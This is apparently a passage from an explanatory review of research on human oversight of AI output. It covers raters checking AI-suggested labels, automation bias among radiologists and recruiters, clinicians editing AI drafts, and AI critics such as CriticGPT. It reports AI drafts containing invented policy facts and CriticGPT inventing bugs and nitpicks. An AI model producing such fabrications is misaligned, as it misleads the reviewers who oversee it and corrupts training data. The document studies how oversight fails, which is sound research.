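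Attitudes toward AI had a clearer effect. A week before the task, 1,230 of the raters had answered six questions about AI and automation in a survey that seemed unrelated. The more sceptical half caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for demographics and time spent. The raters who hadn't taken the survey, who are the kind of people a developer would get by simply posting the job, performed much like those who viewed AI favourably.

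These attitudes were not randomly assigned, so something else about the sceptics could explain their results. A habit of saying "incorrect" also helped them, because most of the suggestions were wrong. With a model that is right 19 times in 20, the same habit could easily lower accuracy. In this experiment, the evidence that sceptics catch more errors is stronger than the evidence that they produce better labels.

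The bonus made no clear difference. If every rater had an equal chance of winning it, it was worth an average of 7.5 pence, a weak incentive to study emissions rules. Beck and colleagues also suspect that many raters were already doing their best. The timing data partly support this. Raters spent about 55 seconds on a table whether the suggestion was right or wrong, and whether or not they judged it correctly. But in the regression, raters who took longer over the whole task caught more errors.

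### Errors that a careful look does not reveal

The kind of error mattered more than anything the researchers varied. Raters caught 82 percent of wrong suggestions when the mistake was in the digits and about 77 percent when the number came from the wrong cell of the table, such as last year's emissions instead of this year's. They caught only 31 percent when they had to understand the rules to see the problem.

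A rater can catch a wrong digit just by comparing two numbers, but catching a number from the wrong cell requires checking the row and column. A number can also be where the rater expects it and still break a rule. For example, the rules accepted only figures for the whole company, so a figure for its operations in one country would not count even if it matched the table.

Raters also rejected a right answer because they didn't know the rules. The suggested figure for the phone maker BlackBerry was correct, but only 21 percent of raters judged it correctly. They needed to know that companies can count emissions from purchased electricity in two ways, and few crowdworkers know this. Each of these percentages comes from very few tables, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers.

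Beck and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many of these errors the suggestions caused. Raters who misunderstood a rule might have picked the same wrong figure on their own. But a rater reading the table without help would hardly ever make the same digit error, so when raters approved one, as they did in 18 percent of cases, the suggestion was probably the cause.

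If better models mostly stop making slips but still misread rules, the remaining errors will be the ones reviewers are worst at catching. Reviewers will also have less reason to look for errors, because there will be fewer of them.

### When checking stops paying

A rater who checks a suggestion spends time on it whether or not it turns out to be wrong. Whether that time is well spent depends on a simple calculation:

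expected gain = error rate × chance of catching an error × value of catching it − cost of checking

Suppose checking a suggestion takes 10 cents' worth of a rater's time and catches 80 percent of errors. Suppose also that catching an error is worth $1 to the rater, perhaps because raters who miss too many lose the job. If the model is wrong 20 percent of the time, the average check is worth 0.20 × 0.80 × $1, or 16 cents, which is more than it costs. If the model is wrong 2 percent of the time, the average check is worth 1.6 cents, and a rater who thinks only about pay will approve everything. The break-even point is an error rate of 12.5 percent.

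The table shows what this rater would do with 1,000 suggestions from different models, assuming the rater never rejects a right one after checking it.

| Model's error rate | Does checking pay? | Wrong suggestions | Errors left in the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | Yes | 200 | 40 |
| 13 percent | Yes | 130 | 26 |
| 12 percent | No | 120 | 120 |
| 2 percent | No | 20 | 20 |

The 12 percent model is slightly better than the 13 percent model, but it leaves more than four times as many errors. The 2 percent model leaves the fewest errors, so these results are not a reason to avoid good models, but the rater contributed nothing to the 2 percent model's result.

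The rater and the developer can also disagree about whether checking is worthwhile. If a wrong label costs the developer $10, a check is worth 16 cents to the developer even at a 2 percent error rate, but it still isn't worth the rater's time. Real people rarely know a model's error rate and wouldn't switch from checking everything to checking nothing at one exact point, but the calculation still gives predictions that researchers can test.

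Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested how the effort of checking and the value of a right answer affect overreliance. Participants chose which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. They accepted more wrong suggestions in 25 × 25 mazes than in 10 × 10 mazes, as one would expect if bigger mazes take more work to check.

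Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The highlighting made no clear difference in the two smaller mazes, but in a 50 × 50 maze, where checking without it is tedious, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information but were hard to follow, and they worked no better than the suggestion alone. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw that version accepted no wrong suggestions.

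The researchers paid 114 people one cent for each correct large maze in one half of the task and 50 cents in the other. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the pay was higher. The bonus in the emissions study didn't help, but it was a far weaker incentive, a small chance of £0.75 for the whole job. Raters in that study also needed to know the rules of emissions accounting, whereas anyone with enough patience can solve a maze.

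Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is a strategic choice and not an inevitable feature of human thinking. Their evidence is good for mazes, but it probably makes explanations look more useful than they are in other tasks. People can see when a maze path goes through a wall, while a language model's reasons for a wrong answer can sound as convincing as its reasons for a right one. The experiments also kept the AI's error rate constant, so they don't show whether people check less when a model improves.

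### Recruiters with a better and a worse tool

Dell'Acqua did vary the error rate in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. In his mathematical model, a recruiter sees a machine's assessment of a candidate, estimates the chance that the candidate is good, and can then investigate to find out for certain. A right decision is worth 1, and investigating subtracts C. If C is 0.1, the recruiter investigates every candidate whose chance of being good is between 10 and 90 percent and follows the machine on the rest. A more precise machine leaves fewer candidates in that range, so the recruiter investigates fewer.

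The quality of the recruiter's decisions therefore follows a U-shaped curve as the machine improves. A recruiter with a useless machine investigates everyone and makes no mistakes, while one with a perfect machine has no need to investigate. Between these extremes, the recruiter trusts the machine on some candidates it has got wrong. The left end of the curve is so high only because recruiters in the model always find the truth when they make the effort. Dell'Acqua notes that with fallible recruiters the curve would look more like a J, with the best decisions made when the machine is perfect.

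Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide which candidates had enough mathematical ability for an interview. He had built the applications from an international survey that included maths tests, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters worked alone or with a tool that was right about 75 percent, about 85 percent or more than 99 percent of the time. He told those with a tool how accurate it was. They all practised on 12 applications with feedback, and he scored their decisions on the other 32. The table shows his estimates, which leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

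| Tool's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | – | 20 | 72.3 percent |
| About 75 percent | 53 percent | 30 | 75.4 percent |
| About 85 percent | 74 percent | 19 | 74.4 percent |
| Over 99 percent | 85 percent | 19 | 84.8 percent |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters did better with a 75 percent accurate tool than with an 85 percent accurate one because the better tool made them less attentive. Recruiters did spend about 11 seconds longer on each application with the 75 percent tool. But those with the 85 percent tool spent about as long as those with no tool, so it would be more accurate to say that the worse tool made recruiters more attentive.

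The evidence that recruiters with the worse tool made better decisions is weak. The one-point difference in accuracy could easily be chance (p = 0.52). They did score higher on a measure that also accounted for their confidence, but that result is borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time and effort. He also points out that, besides giving different accuracy figures, the instructions described the better tool as performing "very well" and the worse one as performing "well", so the wording could have influenced recruiters too.

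Dell'Acqua doesn't report the most relevant figure, the share of wrong recommendations that recruiters accepted. The averages in the table imply that it was about 50 percent with the 85 percent tool and about 5 percent with the 75 percent tool. Recruiters also rejected more of the right recommendations from the worse tool, about 31 percent compared with 22 percent. The 5 percent figure looks too low for people who misjudged 28 percent of candidates on their own, so the size of the gap is doubtful, but its direction is what the cost-benefit account predicts.

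Collins draws the opposite practical lesson from Dell'Acqua, arguing that if accuracy is all that matters, it would be better to remove the recruiters. Recruiters using the tool that was 85 percent accurate scored 74 percent, which is worse than the tool would have done alone. His argument seems right for this hiring task, but it doesn't help a developer who needs people to find the model's errors.

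### When errors are rare

Even the better of the two tools gave recruiters many errors to find. Research on visual search covers much rarer targets, such as a weapon in a baggage scan or a cancer in a mammogram. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment that started this work, in which the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 percent when Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50 percent to 1 percent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites experiments in which untrained people missed at least 40 percent of targets when 10 percent of images or fewer contained one. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, researchers have found that radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare, and have had trouble reducing the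 effect.

In the basic version of these experiments, no machine suggests an answer, so people miss things simply because they are rare. A very good model makes few errors, so reviewers would probably overlook some of them even if its suggestions did not influence them.

Researchers disagree about why this happens. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blame lapses of attention, based on a search task with 60 people. The more established explanation is that people can still tell targets from other items but demand more evidence before they report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe this as a consistent finding in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. As a result, people miss more targets and usually raise fewer false alarms. Raters made the same tradeoff when they had to type in a correction.

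Incentives explain part of the effect. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, but rarity still influenced them more than reward did. A rater trying only to maximise expected gain would weigh both equally, since a target that is half as common but worth twice as much gives the same expected gain.

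This research may not fully apply to labelling, because the effect seems to depend on feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe recent experiments on road hazards and abnormal blood cells in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets only if they learned whether their answers were right. Without feedback, the shift disappeared. In some sorting tasks it reversed, and people began to put borderline cases in the category that had become rare. Raters who review suggestions often get no feedback on individual decisions, so the rarity of errors may affect them less than it affects people in the laboratory. Some might start to see errors in correct suggestions. Testing this would require varying the error rate of suggested labels from 20 percent down to 1 or 2 percent while withholding feedback.

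How long reviewers have been working may also matter. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a dissertation that includes the emissions study, describes another experiment in which people labeled statements for hate speech. As they went on, they became slightly less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive. Ten tables are too few to show such a drift, so the emissions study may understate how much reviewers miss on an ordinary working day.

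Habits can outlast the conditions that created them. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a short run of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more ready to report targets later, when targets were rare again and feedback had stopped. A rater who gets used to a reliable model could develop the opposite habit and keep approving its suggestions after it moves on to harder material and makes more mistakes.

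### Whether expertise protects

An expert should be able to check a suggestion faster and catch more errors, so checking is more worthwhile for experts. The best-known test of this is *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 study by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to the standard BI-RADS categories, which describe how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the categories. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

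| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 percent | 19.8 percent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 percent | 24.8 percent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 percent | 45.5 percent |

Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. These figures don't show how many they would have misjudged without a suggestion, so the errors can't all be counted as automation bias. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, so the rarity of errors doesn't easily explain the results either. Checking would have been worthwhile for anyone who knew that rate, but the radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. This may have led them to trust the system, but testing that would require another group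 that saw errors from the start.

In a 2025 study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless blood vessel as a suspected aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 63 percent of readings without AI but in only 23 percent with the false mark. For moderately experienced readers, the figure fell from 60 to 47 percent, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63 percent.

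The last result comes from only 30 readings per group in each condition, so it doesn't prove that experts are immune. A false mark may be easier to resist than a wrong category, because it shows an expert exactly where to look, and the expert can see that the vessel is harmless. When the AI fails to mark a problem, the expert doesn't get that help. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports a study in which the median reader detected 71 percent of cancers normally but only 39 percent when the AI had wrongly cleared the image. The readers also looked at those cancers less often and for less time. The policy experts who started from GPT-4's list of topics had the same difficulty with topics the list left out.

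Suggestions can also change how sure people feel. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study of trainee radiologists, asked them why they revised their assessments after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the category, their reasons were fairly evenly mixed, and included that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A developer who sends only low-confidence labels for a second check could therefore miss errors that raters feel sure about because of a suggestion.

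In Dell'Acqua's study, experienced recruiters with the 75 percent accurate tool were 3.1 points more accurate than experienced recruiters without a tool, while less experienced recruiters gained only 0.4 points. With the nearly perfect tool, experienced recruiters gained 10.9 points and less experienced ones gained 16.8. Neither difference between the groups is large compared with its margin of error, but together they suggest that experienced people are more willing to overrule a machine, whether or not it is wrong. That makes them more useful as reviewers of a poor model. To review a very good one, they also need to recognise its few mistakes, and their experience helps with that only if it covered the kind of mistake the model makes.

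## Editing AI-written drafts

Omissions are the hardest thing to check when editing a draft. Suppose a patient asks whether she can swim after cataract surgery, and an AI drafts a reply that doesn't tell her to come back if her sight gets worse. To notice the omission, a doctor has to think about what a good reply would contain, which is most of the work of writing one.

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of AI help with scientific writing, distinguishes errors of omission like this one, where people fail to notice what the AI missed, from errors of commission, where they accept something wrong. People made both kinds of error with older automation in aviation and monitoring tasks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

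AI drafts often contain errors that an editor could miss. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 565 medical notes that three commercial AI products had drafted from 142 consultations. They found at least one verified failure in 31 percent of the notes and an omission in 15 percent. The counting method matters a lot, since omissions made up 23 percent of the errors in this audit and between 54 and 86 percent in others. An audit of drafts can't show how many of these failures clinicians would catch before signing the notes, though their sign-off is usually cited as the safeguard.

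### From draft to training example

Raters wrote the example answers for InstructGPT. A cheaper method is to have a model write the answers and ask raters to correct them. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, describe how this works for a chatbot that answers employees' questions about company policy. Two people used to write each practice conversation, one as the employee and one as the adviser. Now a language model can take the adviser's part:

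1. The rater asks a question that a company document should answer, for instance about parental leave.
2. The model drafts a reply from the document.
3. The rater checks the draft against the document and corrects it.
4. The conversation so far, together with the corrected reply, becomes one training example, and the rater asks the next question.

Developers then fine-tune a model on these examples, which means they continue its training on a small, specialised dataset. For each example, the training process tries to reduce this number:

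loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gives to the first word of the example reply, p₂ is the probability it gives to the second word given the first, and so on. (Models actually work with pieces of words.) Reducing the loss makes the example's words more likely. The formula gives equal weight to the rater's words and the model's words, so if a rater changes 10 words of a 160-word draft, the other 150 count as much as if the rater had chosen them. A missing warning has no term in the sum, and training on the words around the gap makes replies without the warning more likely.

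The effect also depends on which model wrote the draft. A model trained on its own corrected drafts already assigns high probability to most of the words, so it learns mainly from the corrections. A model trained on another model's corrected drafts also learns the other model's habits, including those the raters never thought about.

### Invented facts in replies to employees

Ashktorab and colleagues tested what people do with faulty drafts. They asked 34 people at their own company to answer eight employee questions each, for a total of 272 answers. Participants worked from a policy document and a reply written by Flan-T5-XXL, an older AI model, with a copy button beside the reply. For four of the eight questions, the reply sounded relevant but the document did not support it.

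Each person also worked with one of three devices meant to make them think, which appeared on half of their tasks:

- "Formulate" made people write their own answer before they saw the AI's.
- "Highlight" coloured the parts of the document that most resembled the AI's reply.
- "Read first" showed people the document on its own before the rest of the task.

The researchers scored the answers with six yes-or-no questions about accuracy, completeness and faithfulness to the document. The average score was 5.77 when the AI's reply was sound and 4.34 when it contained invented facts. They conclude that invented facts lower the quality of the data. But over-reliance can't explain the whole drop, because people used some of the AI's text in only 13 percent of tasks when the reply was unsound, compared with 92 percent when it was sound. Even if every answer that borrowed from an unsound reply had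 scored zero, the average would have fallen by about 0.8 points, just over half of the actual difference.

Question difficulty and the lack of a good draft probably explain the rest. Everyone got the same eight questions with the same AI replies, and the questions the model got wrong may also have been harder for people. For example, the right answer to a question about maternity leave was that the adviser didn't know and the employee should ask her manager. On the questions the model got wrong, people also lacked the good draft that helped them on the others.

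None of the devices clearly protected people from invented facts. Ashktorab and colleagues report that overall quality was better when a device was present, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). People in the "formulate" group used the AI's text in 61 percent of the tasks where the device was absent, compared with 42 percent in the "highlight" group. The researchers suspect that the "formulate" group was making up for the effort of writing their own answers on the other tasks. That is plausible, but this difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.09).

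More surprisingly, some people found the right answer but still kept the AI's wrong one. One question was about booking a hotel for a personal trip, and the AI wrongly said that the employee could use the corporate credit card. Some people kept that sentence and added the correct rule, which is to pay with a personal card, so their reply contradicted itself. Editing text lets a rater keep an error alongside its correction, which isn't possible when the rater has to accept or reject a label. A model trained on the edited text then learns from both the error and the correction.

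Borrowed content can also be hard to trace. One person in the "formulate" group first wrote that they didn't have the information. After seeing the AI's reply, they told the employee to sign up for benefits with the new employer, as the AI had claimed. They put this in their own words and never pressed the copy button. The same was true of 45 of the 142 answers that drew on the AI's text, so a developer who measured reliance by logging use of the copy button would miss about a third of these answers.

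### Doctors who edit replies to patients

Edited drafts have mostly been studied in hospitals, because many now use a language model to draft replies to patients' messages. In an early study, *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), six cancer specialists in Boston responded to realistic messages from invented patients. Each doctor answered 26 messages as usual, and later edited GPT-4's drafts until they were fit to send.

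The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. Doctors who hadn't taken part in the writing sorted the content into ten categories. The edited replies differed clearly in their mix of content from the doctors' own replies, but not detectably from the drafts. Agreement between the doctors who wrote the replies rose from a kappa of 0.10, barely better than chance, when they wrote their own to 0.52 when they edited drafts. Some of this rise must come from the draft text they shared, as with suggested labels.

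Much of the added length was general information, self-care advice and instructions for what to do if things got worse. A doctor who has time to type only 34 words may be glad to send this material when it is already written. The drafts were also less likely than the doctors to tell patients to come in, urgently or otherwise. Saved typing doesn't explain this as well, since "please come in today" is only four words. Doctors may have added some of these instructions while editing, but not enough to detectably change the overall mix of content.

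This could affect patients' safety. The doctors thought an unedited draft risked severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments and death in one. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was or failed to make the urgency clear. Chen and colleagues suspect the doctors were adopting the model's assessment of the patient when they only needed its help with the wording.

A newer study, *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), found more favorable results for AI drafts. Nine eye surgeons in India worked on 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft by GPT-4o, and a third told the model what to change in its draft. The surgeons then rated one another's answers without knowing how they had been produced. They judged both kinds of assisted answer to be more accurate, more complete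 and less harmful than the ones from scratch. They rated 14 answers from scratch as harmful, compared with seven edited drafts and five drafts that the model revised on instruction.

However, the surgeons who could edit the text directly changed only 34 of the 144 drafts. Because about three-quarters of the "edited" answers were unchanged GPT-4o drafts, the study is better evidence that GPT-4o could beat a busy surgeon's short reply than that surgeons improve drafts. The surgeons also saved time only when they left a draft unchanged. Editing a draft took 50 seconds on average, about as long as writing an answer from scratch (52 seconds), while an unchanged draft took about 21 seconds, judging from the study's figures.

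When surgeons did edit the text, they made 39 deletions, 27 substitutions and 14 additions. One surgeon explained that a new sentence has to match the draft's style and that finding a place for it takes thought. Filling a gap therefore takes more effort than removing a mistake, and it is also harder to think of.

The surgeons did correct plain errors. When GPT-4o told one patient that no needle goes into the eye during surgery, a surgeon changed the answer to say that one does. They were less strict with advice that merely differed from their own. One surgeon left in a recommendation to wait a week before washing the hair, although he would have said two, because it was "not completely wrong". This may suit a hospital that wants all its patients to get the same instructions, but someone using the surgeons' answers to learn what they recommend would record one week when this surgeon's advice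 is two.

Clinicians often choose not to use AI drafts at all. In a large New York health system, 75 professionals used only 19.4 percent of the drafts they got, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that use was also low in real-world trials and that clinicians nearly always had to edit drafts before sending them. Poor quality may be one reason. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, describes a Dartmouth study of 146,000 messages in which AI replies were often too long and skipped the follow-up questions a doctor would ask.

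*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that clinicians at another hospital, outside the English-speaking world, started from the draft in 58 percent of cases. Those who used more than a tenth of a draft kept about 86 percent of its words. They wrote faster but spent longer reading, so they saved no time overall. These clinicians seem to have decided first whether a draft was usable and then changed little. A rater whose job is to correct drafts may not be able to start from a blank page, so the low use of drafts in hospitals is only limited reassurance about training data.

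### When experts' edits stop adding value

If experts can no longer improve a model's drafts, either the drafts are already as good as the experts could make them or the experts have stopped using their own knowledge. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem at Google in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. Their AI system questioned actors who played patients in 60 scenarios, then drafted a diagnosis, a treatment plan and a message to the patient. A group of early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same in those scenarios. More experienced doctors edited all the drafts without knowing who had written them, and independent doctors rated the diagnoses before and after the edits.

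The experienced doctors' edits improved the diagnoses in 20 percent of the early-career doctors' cases and 17 percent of those from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They improved only four of the AI's 60 diagnoses (7 percent) and made 13 (22 percent) worse.

The AI's drafts were better to begin with, so they left less room for improvement. This can't be the whole explanation, because the reviewers also missed a lot. According to an automatic scorer, the AI group's treatment plans covered only 38.5 percent of the steps that the scenarios required, and the independent doctors thought that reviewers had failed to edit the notes appropriately in most cases. The drafts may have kept reviewers from thinking of the missing steps, or the reviewers may not have thought of them anyway. The experiment can't show which, because the reviewers never wrote their own plans for the same patients.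 The AI ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now an old model, and better drafts would make the question harder to settle from the edits alone.

An expert may change little in a draft because the draft is good or because the expert is anchored on it. To tell which, a researcher needs three answers to every question: the unedited draft, an expert's edited version, and an answer by a comparable expert who has not seen the draft. Average quality scores for the three would not be enough. If the experts' own answers score 50 and the drafts score 80 both before and after editing, the experts may have had nothing to add, or anchoring may have kept them from adding things they knew and the drafts lacked.

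The better test is to list the necessary points that are missing from the drafts and count how many the experts supply in each condition. This invented example has 100 such points:

| | Experts have little to add | Experts are anchored |
|---|---|---|
| Points in answers written without a draft | 5 | 40 |
| Points added while editing the draft | 5 | 10 |

In the first case, the draft does no harm, because experts miss the same points without it. In the second, experts who start from the draft leave out 30 of the 40 points they would otherwise have supplied. The average scores could be the same in both cases. The experts who write without a draft also need enough time and a reason to give a full answer. Otherwise they may leave out things they know because typing is tedious, as the cancer specialists with their 34-word replies perhaps did, and the test will underestimate how many points the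 draft led experts to omit.

The studies of doctors come close to this design, but each lacks part of it. Sharma and colleagues compared surgeons' own answers with edited drafts but did not rate the untouched drafts as a separate group. Vedadi and colleagues rated drafts before and after editing but had no answers that the reviewers wrote themselves. The Boston study had all three versions, but its content analysis compared broad categories and did not count correct points that doctors lost.

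Researchers can also plant errors in drafts and check which ones remain after editing. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) did this with 20 chest scans and three readers, two of whom were still in training. GPT-4 wrote simulated drafts, half of which contained one to three deliberate errors. With drafts, the median time per report fell from 573 to 435 seconds, and the average number of serious errors was 0.27, compared with 0.38 without them.

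That result amounts to about eight errors in one condition and 11 in the other, far too few to show that readers can safely work from faulty drafts. Readers in the comparison condition edited a standard template that described every organ as normal, so they could also miss a problem by leaving a sentence unchanged. The study therefore can't show how editing either kind of text compares with writing from scratch. Several of the researchers also work for a radiology AI company.

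Reviewers might notice more omissions if they could see how other people had answered similar questions. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, tested this idea with an AI checker at Stanford. When the checker was given up to five earlier replies to similar messages, the errors it listed matched a physician's list exactly for 50 of 100 drafts, compared with 33 when it was given only the draft and the patient's details. It improved particularly at spotting incomplete drafts. But the earlier replies came from a period when clinicians were already getting AI drafts. If clinicians regularly left the same omission uncorrected, the checker could treat it as normal practice.

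### Traces in the text and in the writer

Even a well-corrected draft can keep features of the machine's writing. Translators have corrected machine translations for years, a practice they call post-editing. *Post-editese* (2019) compared post-edited translations with ones made from scratch by people. The post-edited texts were simpler, more standardised and closer to the source language, although earlier studies had found post-edited translations to be as good or better. The translation systems of 2019 are long out of date, so the traces may look different now. They would still be hard to catch in a quality check, because each sentence can be acceptable even when the collection as a whole is more uniform than what people would have written.

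A draft can also change what the writer thinks. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant shifted both the opinions in the posts, as judged by 500 independent raters, and the writers' own opinions in a survey afterwards.

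The survey came after the writing task, so the experiment can't show whether the change lasts for weeks. But if editing drafts has a similar effect, it could influence a rater's later judgments, even when no AI output is shown. A developer who wants a blind answer on a disputed topic would do better to ask someone who hasn't just edited a model's drafts about it.

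## AI assistants for people who judge model answers

An experienced programmer may need an hour to find a bug in a short program, and most people could not find the flaw in an argument about contract law. When answers are this hard to check, developers can hire experts or pay for more time. A cheaper option is to give raters an AI assistant that comments on the answer.

The assistant may repeat the answer's mistakes, especially when the same model writes both, as in some experiments. An assistant is useful for oversight only if it helps raters reject wrong answers as well as accept right ones. Raters with the assistant must also do better than the assistant alone, because otherwise the developer could leave the raters out.

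### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained models to write short critiques of answers. The answers were summaries of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. Raters had to list every flaw they could find. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the best model and could click a button to copy one into their list.

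Raters with critiques may have made longer lists only because they accepted bad critiques, so the researchers asked people to write some summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Raters found that flaw 45 percent of the time with critiques and 27 percent without them. The people who planted the flaws also judged the other criticisms on the raters' lists, and considered 71 percent of them valid when raters had assistance and 73 percent when they didn't.

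This is good evidence that critiques can direct people to real flaws they would have missed. But raters did not examine the critiques very actively, since they edited only 15.3 percent of the ones they adopted. They listed an average of 0.96 valid criticisms per summary with assistance and 0.62 without it. Because the share of criticisms that were valid held steady, this implies that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

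Critiques also lowered the grades raters gave to summaries written by the model, from an average of 5.6 out of 7 without critiques to 4.9 with them. Translators likewise gave lower scores when a tool had highlighted possible errors. Some of the drop in Saunders's experiment must be deserved, because raters found more real flaws. But most of the additional criticisms were minor, and the experiment had no independent grade to show whether 5.6 or 4.9 was more accurate.

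A model's critiques can help raters only with flaws that the model can put into words. Saunders and colleagues found signs that their models could sometimes recognize a flawed answer but not explain what was wrong with it. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the researchers found no clear trend toward a smaller gap between recognizing flaws and explaining them.

### A critic for computer code

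McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tried the same idea on harder material. They trained CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4, to review code that ChatGPT had written. Training a critic with human feedback raises the original problem again, since raters who can't find a bug also can't tell whether a critique has found it. The researchers got around this by having contractors plant the bugs:

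1. A contractor edited ChatGPT's code to add a subtle bug and described it as if they had found it during a review.
2. The contractor checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, and made it subtler if necessary.
3. The contractor ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing what the bug was.
4. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to train CriticGPT.

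McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors from the group that produced ChatGPT's training data. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than they did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

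Other contractors, who didn't know who had written each critique, preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones more than 80 percent of the time for planted bugs and 63 percent of the time for bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself. Those natural bugs are closer to what raters face at work, although a person had already found each of them. The researchers acknowledge that preferences partly reflect style, so the number of planted bugs caught is better evidence of skill.

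CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivial matters much more often than people did. The two problems are hard to separate, because a critic that lists more complaints will catch more real bugs and also make more false claims. The researchers controlled the length of the list by generating many critiques and choosing the one with the highest score on this formula:

score = reward model's rating + k × number of problems highlighted

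A higher k favours longer critiques. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would produce the best training data. To find out, they would have had to collect data and train a model separately for each one.

In another test, contractors wrote reviews in a form that already contained CriticGPT's critique. They covered the serious problems much more fully than contractors working alone, but no more fully than CriticGPT alone. Their reviews contained fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT's, but more than those of unassisted contractors. The contractors did contribute something, because for a given level of coverage, the assisted reviews contained fewer false complaints than CriticGPT's did at any setting of k.

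Contractors did this mostly by deleting. They often kept the AI's comments unchanged or removed them, but rarely added their own. The surgeons who edited drafts for patients behaved similarly. A person who mainly deletes can keep the critic's false claims out of the dataset but does little about the bugs the critic misses. The study doesn't show whether the pre-filled form made contractors miss those bugs too.

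McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors rechecked "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings to only 6 percent.

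The 24 percent covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and the contractors had just read an argument that the answer was bad. The 6 percent comes from an ordinary recheck, so the difference can't be read as a fourfold improvement. The result does show that a critic can help a developer decide which labels to check again. The researchers warn that critics could also introduce new, consistent biases into labels, and they did not train a model on the assisted reviews to see the effect.

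### How a person with a chatbot can beat both

Another early result seemed to show that ordinary conversation with a model was enough. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which Bowman and colleagues let people discuss difficult questions with a language model. The participants gave more right answers than either the model alone or people working without it. The questions came from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension.

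One explanation is that people cross-examined the model and caught its mistakes, which is the skill that oversight needs. A duller explanation is that they answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions, and the model gets a share b of those questions right. If the person accepts the model's answer to everything else, the gain over the model alone is:

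gain = k × (1 − b)

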